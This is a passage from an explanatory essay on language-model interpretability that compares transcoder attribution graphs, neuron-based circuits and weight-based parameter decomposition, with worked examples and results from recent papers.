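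The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still puts the agreement at about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the paper's own memory tasks. Those prompts may have far more predictable continuations, so the higher figure does not show that replacement models have become twice as good.

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time cannot explain a particular answer. Researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each text:

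1. They run the original model on the text and record its attention patterns (the proportions in which each head mixes the tokens) and the divisors in its rescaling steps. They then hold both fixed.
2. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoders' prediction.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the prediction.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that text. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the transcoders are good. The benefit, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, is that the steps between latents are now all linear. A latent's reading is the sum of contributions from earlier latents, prompt tokens and error terms. In an invented example, a Texas latent with a reading of 5 might get 4 from Dallas latents,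 1.5 from latents for states, −1 from a latent for another country and 0.5 from error terms.

An attribution graph shows all these contributions as arrows between nodes, ending at the model's possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

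### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

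In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents both activate latents that raise the score of the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model takes the two steps, though they also found a shortcut operating alongside them.

They tested this in the original model by setting groups of latents to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the capital-naming group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

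The changed answers are the best part of this evidence, because nothing in the method guarantees that the final answer will change from one state capital to the correct alternative. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues admit that when attention is held fixed, suppressing one latent will almost certainly weaken the latents it feeds directly, because the graph's arrows and the experiment use the same weights. However, researchers often have to push latents well below zero to change the output, probably because the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

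A test on rhyming poems depended less on a single prompt. When Haiku reaches the end of the first line, it often activates latents for a rhyming word before it writes the second. Lindsey and colleagues activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from that quarter, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

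Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error term, averaged over nodes and weighted by their importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that reaches it from the prompt without passing through an error term. If every node gets 10% of its input from error terms, the completeness score is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence is still traceable five steps back.

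Published results follow this pattern. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Over 100 prompts, its completeness score averaged 0.90 and its replacement score 0.62. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8, respectively, for the much smaller GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. CLTs also do better than separate transcoders, at least on these scores. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders.

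A higher replacement score does not always mean a better imitation. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) collects replications and extensions from several organisations. In one, further training brought a replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's, yet its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Zhuo and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder with worse reconstruction could get a higher replacement score than one with better reconstruction by using more active latents.

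### What the graphs leave out

Holding attention fixed means the graph doesn't explain why heads attend to particular tokens. For "The keys to the cabinet", a graph could show that information about a plural moved from "keys" to "cabinet", but not why a head attended to "keys". Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

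Later work has started to fill this gap. A method in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds them to the graphs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. The retrained model's graphs needed about 16 times fewer links between tokens to account for 90% of the attribution.

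Error terms are a harder limit because they have no interpretation and no inputs to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal. Ordinary graphs also omit inactive latents, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off its latents for declining to answer.

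The most serious worry is that a transcoder may produce the right output through a different computation from the network's. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network by hand to compute whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with no active latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table from inputs to final answers, so a graph built from the CLT would have shown one step where the network takes two.

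The penalty on CLTs encourages this. If a latent writes to four layers along a direction of length 1 in each, its joined vector has length 2, not 4, so writing to extra layers adds less to the penalty than activating extra latents there. However, a toy network with 16 possible inputs makes a lookup table unusually easy, and Lange and colleagues call their evidence from real models suggestive. In Gemma 2 2B, separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped the model continue a memorised software licence with "sell". Suppressing these latents changed the word to "selling", and doing the same in an invented licence pushed the model towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT had no matching latents, and its graph made the whole continuation look memorised.

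Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem and measured it by making the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original model. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Separate transcoders have this problem too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares how the outputs of a transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two responses was only about 0.3, and nearly all of it came from latents whose reading and writing directions closely match those of a single MLP neuron.

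## Second view: the parts are the model's own neurons

If, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found, the transcoder latents that behave most like the real MLP are near-copies of single neurons, it is unclear what the other latents add. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early, relying on a few striking examples and on tools that have since improved.

Neurons are attractive partly because they come with the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary, and a graph of neurons needs no error terms to make up for a bad reconstruction. But these advantages matter little if neurons are as hard to interpret as they first seemed. Defenders of neurons have to show that only a few of them matter at any moment, and that a person can describe what each one does.

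### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons had lost earlier comparisons with SAE latents. Arora and colleagues found that this was partly because researchers had used the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers, each a weighted sum of the activations of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Like the numbers in the residual stream, these have no special standing. The neurons' activations come one step earlier, before the down projection mixes them together.

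Arora and colleagues tested both on a standard set of sentences about subject-verb agreement. For "The secretaries near the cars", they measured m, the model's score for "have" minus its score for "has". They then looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons at particular tokens that accounts for m. To test a circuit, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and computed

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

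where m₀ is the value when every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 in the full model, 0.2 with everything averaged out and 3.9 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.7/3.8, or 0.97. They also ablated the circuit itself and computed the same fraction, which they call completeness. A good circuit scores close to 1 on faithfulness and close to 0 on completeness.

Circuits made from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents because of how researchers chose which neurons to include. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which give the change in m for a very small change in an activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two versions of a sentence.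 It is slow, and it is noisy in deep models.

Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one pass. It multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m, computed on a simplified copy of the model. This copy holds fixed everything that the local replacement models of the previous section hold fixed, plus the multiplier inside each SiLU.

One more rule deals with the multiplication inside a gated neuron. The neuron from the first section has gate · x = 2, up · x = 3 and an activation of about 5.3. With the SiLU multiplier fixed at 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3. Multiplying each input by its gradient credits the gate input and the up input with 5.3 each, so the total is twice the activation. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the activation.

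With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, about as good as circuits of the same size made of SAE latents. The researchers ran these final tests on the original model, so the result does not depend on the simplified copy being accurate.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the groups of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Of their interventions, only steering the group for the concept of a state left the top answer unchanged. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the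 model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that some neurons do what their descriptions suggest. It is weaker evidence that a person can read a whole circuit, because the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and left the other 234 out of their account. The 200 neurons account only for the choice between singular and plural, because anything that raises "have" and "has" equally cancels out of m. Many other neurons help the model expect a verb at all. The connections are even harder to read, since the researchers started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

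### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his co-authors misread their own evidence, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

He now says the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. That could explain the cat faces and the car fronts. It's less obvious how it explains the cat legs, or why the images that excite the neuron most contain recognisable whiskers and eyes.

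I find his second correction more convincing. *Zoom In* argued that the network spread the car signal over several dog neurons to store it for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If he is right, the network wasn't storing anything there. He also says that he never saw another example of this kind and knows of no other published one.

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* instead of superposition. On this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and can go on to detect things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata followed neurons during training and saw them develop this way, which matters because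 one can invent a path between almost any two things after the fact.

The two accounts also differ in what they predict for small networks. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should combine features that seldom occur together, however unrelated they are, because those interfere least. Under recursive generalization, its neurons should represent broader categories instead. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with more modern architectural choices, over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had, for example, one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. In a version with the same size and training data but the newer architecture, he judged 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

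That test provides real evidence against superposition, but it concerns an image classifier, and its result depends on judgments about what is easy to interpret.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive activations as one *pole* and its negative activations as another. This suits gated neurons, whose effect reverses with the sign. The essay's best-known estimate for language models, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

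These figures are much higher than the older ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons in OpenAI's 2023 project at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, but part of the difference comes from what he counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The number of meanings per neuron goes up if weak activations are included and down if related meanings are treated as one. Some apparently unrelated texts also have something in common that the older tools missed because they looked only at the preceding words. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, is often active when the next word is "boat". Cammarata says the percentages depend on such choices and people should treat them as a rough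 guide.

*Media Monitor* lists three researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a big update for the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and thought the post would mislead the public about the state of the field. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

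### Strong activations and modes

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model selects a few small MLPs, called experts, for each token and uses one shared expert for all tokens. The team kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

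We can judge whether that is small by the standard we used for SAEs. The invented model from two sections ago has a loss of 2.0, which falls by 0.2 for each tenfold increase in training computation. A 2.9% rise in its loss is 0.058, which would make it about as good as a model trained with half the computation. That's a noticeable decline. But the ablation affects every layer at once, whereas inserting OpenAI's largest SAE at a single layer of GPT-4 made it about as good as a model trained with 10% of the computation. The comparison favors the neurons, but it is loose because it relies on two different models and an invented conversion rate.

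Sparse activity alone doesn't make a neuron interpretable, since a neuron could be strongly active for many unrelated reasons. Tigges and colleagues looked at what each neuron does in different texts. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for the great majority of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

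A mode groups cases by what the model does with them, so two texts that seem unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. For explaining a computation, I think this definition is better than grouping texts by whether they look alike. With this definition, though, a finding of "one dominant mode" doesn't refute the older observation that neurons respond to a strange variety of texts.

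The evidence is also strongest for strong activations. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and short descriptions fit best in those ranges. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the team then tested whether the descriptions could predict a neuron's behaviour, as a later section discusses.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron's output vector stays the same whatever activates the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) base their case for neurons on this fact in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a recent Anthropic method, to turn the vectors into words.

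*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the method. A small change to the residual stream at one layer and token also changes the stream at the last layer, both for that token and for later ones. For very small changes, the relation between the two is a matrix, called a Jacobian. The researchers compute it for many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts and take the average, J. For an activation h, the lens is then

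lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

where W_U is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, and the top few words serve as a description of h. To read a neuron, one can use its output vector in place of h.

The lens averages over prompts to separate what a direction generally stands for from its effect in one prompt. In an invented example, a change along some direction raises the score of "Texas" by 1 in all 1,000 prompts, and raises the score of "Austin" by 30 in just ten of them, all about state capitals. "Austin" ranks first in those ten prompts, but its average increase over all 1,000 is 0.3, so the lens ranks "Texas" first.

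An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the activation, as though every layer used the same coordinates. The J-lens corrects for changes between layers, so it gives readable results earlier in the model. But its output is mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers, and it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the noise with a version called the J++ lens, which computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster of similar activations and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings.

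Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to answer three standard objections to using neurons as components. One is that a neuron responds to unrelated things. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds "John" in texts about both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel looks polysemantic judged by the texts, but its contribution is the same in both. The 1% figure may be somewhat too low, because the J-lens could miss a second contribution that has no one-word name.

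Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This counts against another objection, that layers represent the same concept too differently for anyone to compare a neuron in layer 5 with one in layer 20. The finding is in slight tension with the reason for having a J-lens, which was to correct for differences between layers. Presumably the differences are real but small enough, over most of the model, for a neuron's output to stay recognisable.

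The remaining objection is that facts are spread over many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap agree that they are. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. This is more useful for understanding how the model recalls a fact than for deleting the fact, since no single neuron holds it. A companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), uses neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. A later section compares its results with those of simpler tools.

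### How many neurons a model needs

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts as inneratom-ai checked whether it holds for others. The group took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole MLP, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

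In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed falls as the models get bigger. In Gemma 3, for example, it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons in that family grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token rises steeply.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
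| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

None of these dense models is close to the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for its own model. That figure excludes the shared expert, whose 512 neurons Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, the model kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons per layer, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together and kept only the strongest, 12% were enough.

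The router, which sends each token to its experts, may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. If these are already alike, the neuron will seem selective even if it does little selecting itself. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

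These results show how many neurons a person would have to read through. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. The SAEs in Qwen-Scope use 50 or 100 latents per token at each layer, few enough for a person to look through. The comparison favors the SAEs, because they reach that number by leaving out part of the activation. Still, anyone who prefers neurons will need a good way to group them, as Arora and colleagues also say. None of this shows that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata's 90% is about that question, and inneratom-ai plans to study it separately.

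### Where the superposition went

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition happens in the residual stream and not in the neurons. If so, neurons could be mostly clean even though the model uses superposition.

Her first reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The rough arithmetic that follows is mine, not hers. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two unrelated directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If N neurons each add such a direction at strength 1, their combined interference with a later neuron that reads an unrelated direction is about √N/64. If all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B were active, this would be 1.9, enough to obscure a signal of strength 1. If only 320 were active, it would be 0.28, and the signal would stand out. A stream that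 carries many directions therefore works best when few neurons are active at a time, and a neuron with many unrelated functions would be active more often.

Linsefors also points out that the stream has a much greater need for compression, which fits the first section's figures, where neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions. Models could in principle correct the errors that interference causes, but she thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. Her last reason is that VPD, a method for splitting up weights described in the next section, found fewer working pieces in MLP layers than there are neurons. If neurons stored extra features in superposition, one would expect more pieces than neurons, though this evidence is only as reliable as VPD itself.

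Not everyone at Anthropic agrees with the return to neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that neurons are polysemantic, contributing to different features in different contexts. But they agree with Linsefors that the residual stream is crowded. As a result, two unrelated components can have a large weight between them simply because their directions overlap in the stream. They call such weights interference weights and believe these either do nothing for the model's behaviour or harm it. So even if every neuron had one clear function, researchers would have to identify the interference weights before they could work out the model's computation from the connections between neurons.

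### Training models to be legible

The arguments so far are about models that nobody designed to be readable. Another option is to design a model to be readable from the start and accept whatever drawbacks that brings.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task did not need and studied the circuit that remained. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies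 the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

These are probably the clearest circuits anyone has found in a language model, but they come from models far too weak to be useful. For a given model size, making the weights sparser makes the predictions worse. Larger models make up some of the difference, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability.

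Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is a much larger model with a different design. It keeps ordinary neurons and passes its internal state through a layer of concepts just before the output. About 33,000 of these concepts have labels from the start, and the model learns roughly 100,000 more during training. An extra channel carries information that the concepts don't capture. Since each concept adds directly to the output scores, a user can see how much each one contributed to a word and can turn it up or down. Guide Labs says that the model reaches about 90% of the capability of existing models with less training data. That is a far smaller loss of capability than weight sparsity causes, but the design also explains less. The concept layer shows which concepts led to a word, while the computation that produced those concepts remains as opaque as in any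 other model.

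## Third view: the parts are pieces of the weights

Latents and neurons both describe a model's activations, which some researchers think are the wrong things to take apart. Activations are the inputs and results of the computation, while the weights, together with the non-linear steps between them, do the computing. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* compares activations to a model's thoughts and points out that reading thoughts does not immediately explain what produced them.

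*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) directs this argument mainly at transcoders. A transcoder's function has a different form from the MLP layer's, so even a good imitation doesn't show which of the model's weights to change to remove a behaviour, and it may fail on text unlike its training data. Researchers can still steer the model with a transcoder's latents, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the Dallas experiment, but they have to intervene every time the model runs, whereas a change to the weights is permanent.

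The alternative is parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights themselves. It works on any weight matrix, so it applies to attention layers as well as MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues want the components to meet four demands:

- They add up to the model's original weights.
- As few as possible matter for any one input.
- Every subset that contains the ones that matter is enough to produce the model's output on that input.
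- Each is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole model could count as a single component.

### Splitting a matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, fully defined by one reading direction v and one writing direction u. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v, then writes u scaled by the result. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

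For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) is the sum of two subcomponents, A and B:

| Subcomponent | Reads | Writes | Rows of its matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) and (1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) and (2, −2) |

For the input (1, 1), A's reading is 2, so it writes (6, 2). B's reading is 0, so it writes nothing. Deleting B changes all four numbers in the matrix but leaves the output at (6, 2). For the input (1, −1), A writes nothing and the whole output comes from B.

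We could also split the matrix into its two columns. One subcomponent would read (1, 0) and write (4, 3), and the other would read (0, 1) and write (2, −1). These add up to the same matrix, but the input (1, 1) needs both of them. If the model's activations mostly lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), A and B are the better choice because each input needs only one of them.

Splitting an MLP's matrices by neuron also gives rank-one pieces, one for each neuron in each matrix. Parameter decomposition can use other directions if they leave more of the weights unused. A subcomponent can also be unused because later layers don't use its output, so Bushnaq and colleagues judge importance by the model's final output.

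### How VPD learns the pieces

Goodfire published adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) in May 2026. The method trains the subcomponents together with a second network called the causal importance function. For each token, this network takes in the activations entering every weight matrix and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the network predicts that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, will not change the model's output, and 1 means it predicts that the subcomponent has to stay.

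Training tests these predictions by ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.6 any strength from 0.6 to 1. The model then runs with these altered weights, and the loss measures how far its predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones.

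The causal importance function could keep this loss low by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. To prevent this, the minimality loss sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, two subcomponents with importance 0.5 add 0.5 to the loss, while one at 1 and one at 0 add 1. At p = 0.4, the two at 0.5 add about 1.5, and the other pair still adds 1. The loss is therefore easy to optimise early in training and favours importances near 0 or 1 by the end.

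A further penalty discourages subcomponents that combine two unrelated functions. If two circuits share a reading direction or a writing direction, the sum of their subcomponents is still a rank-one matrix, and the minimality loss does not favor separating them. The penalty rises slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters, so one subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens adds more to the loss than two that each matter on a quarter do together.

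Any part of a matrix that the subcomponents don't cover goes into a remainder, which training keeps small and always treats as removable.

### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

Requiring *every* subset to work is much stricter than the usual test, which removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the usual test would count both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the output by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

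The strict requirement also rules out lookup tables. One could create a separate component for each training text, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as important only there. Much like the toy cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues studied, these components would match the model perfectly without explaining it. But under VPD's rule, the components for other texts may stay on at any strength, which would ruin the output.

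There are far too many combinations to test them all. Random values of r are enough to estimate the average error but can miss the worst cases. VPD therefore also uses an adversary, which adjusts r step by step to make the model's output as wrong as possible. The subcomponents and their causal importances are then trained to keep the output accurate even with those values of r.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an adversary with no limits would be too strict. In an invented example, 500 idle subcomponents each contribute +0.01 of interference and another 500 each contribute -0.01. These contributions cancel out, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of 5. When evaluating a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find flaws that recur.

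VPD has two predecessors. The first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), represented each component as a vector as long as the model's entire list of weights, so every component took as much memory as the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the second, SPD, which added the rank-one subcomponents and the random ablations. SPD could handle somewhat larger models than APD, was less sensitive to its settings and no longer shrank the learned weights, but the paper tested it mostly on toy models. VPD added the adversary and the penalty on frequent use.

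### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained. It has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these matter for a given token.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different versions of its weights. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

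| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

VPD's 12% is a good result because it covers every layer at once. OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 10% on a similar measure while replacing only one layer. The comparison is rough, though, because GPT-4 is much larger than the model VPD was applied to, and the two teams estimated their figures differently.

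The adversary does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much it changed the model's predictions, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. So the decomposition clearly fails the requirement that every subset should work.

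The researchers reply that the decomposition only has to withstand the ablations people are likely to make. That's reasonable for someone who wants to edit the model. But they also wanted the strict demand so that explanations of single texts would combine into an explanation of the whole model, and they say it is unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough for that.

### Attention spread over several heads

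VPD's clearest advance is in attention layers. A head decides how much one token attends to an earlier one by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query computed from the later token and a key computed from the earlier one. Splitting both matrices into subcomponents turns this score into a sum with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, each term is

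(v_query · x_later) × (u_query · u_key) × (v_key · x_earlier)

The middle factor shows how strongly the pair interacts in a particular head, so researchers can see which part of each token produced the attention. Ordinary attribution graphs don't include this information.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents in the second layer that makes tokens attend to those just before them. Both matter on more than 96% of tokens. The pair is strongest in one head but also operates in others. Subtracting its contribution removes most of the attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most of the other query subcomponents hardly changed attention. This is good evidence that the model spreads a single function over several heads, so studying one head at a time would split that function up.

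Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This pair is rather crude, and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The team also looked for the subcomponents that matter for a single prediction, the model's continuation of "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They searched first with the adversary and then without it.

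Without the adversary, six subcomponents were enough. Four carry information about being female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the adversary could set the strengths of all the others, that probability fell below 0.0005. With the adversary included from the start, the circuit had 150 subcomponents, and the lowest probability of "her" the researchers found was 0.443.

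Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents can produce the answer but leave out whatever keeps the model from giving other answers. They suspect that many published circuits have the same problem. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, for example, passed a test that set all the other neurons to their averages at once, which is easier to pass than an adversarial test. A person can follow six subcomponents, though, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150. Their graphs also only estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone.

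### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the prediction loss less than cross-layer or per-layer transcoders did. This result held for three ways of counting parts, which matters because a latent that writes to four layers is hard to compare with a piece of one matrix.

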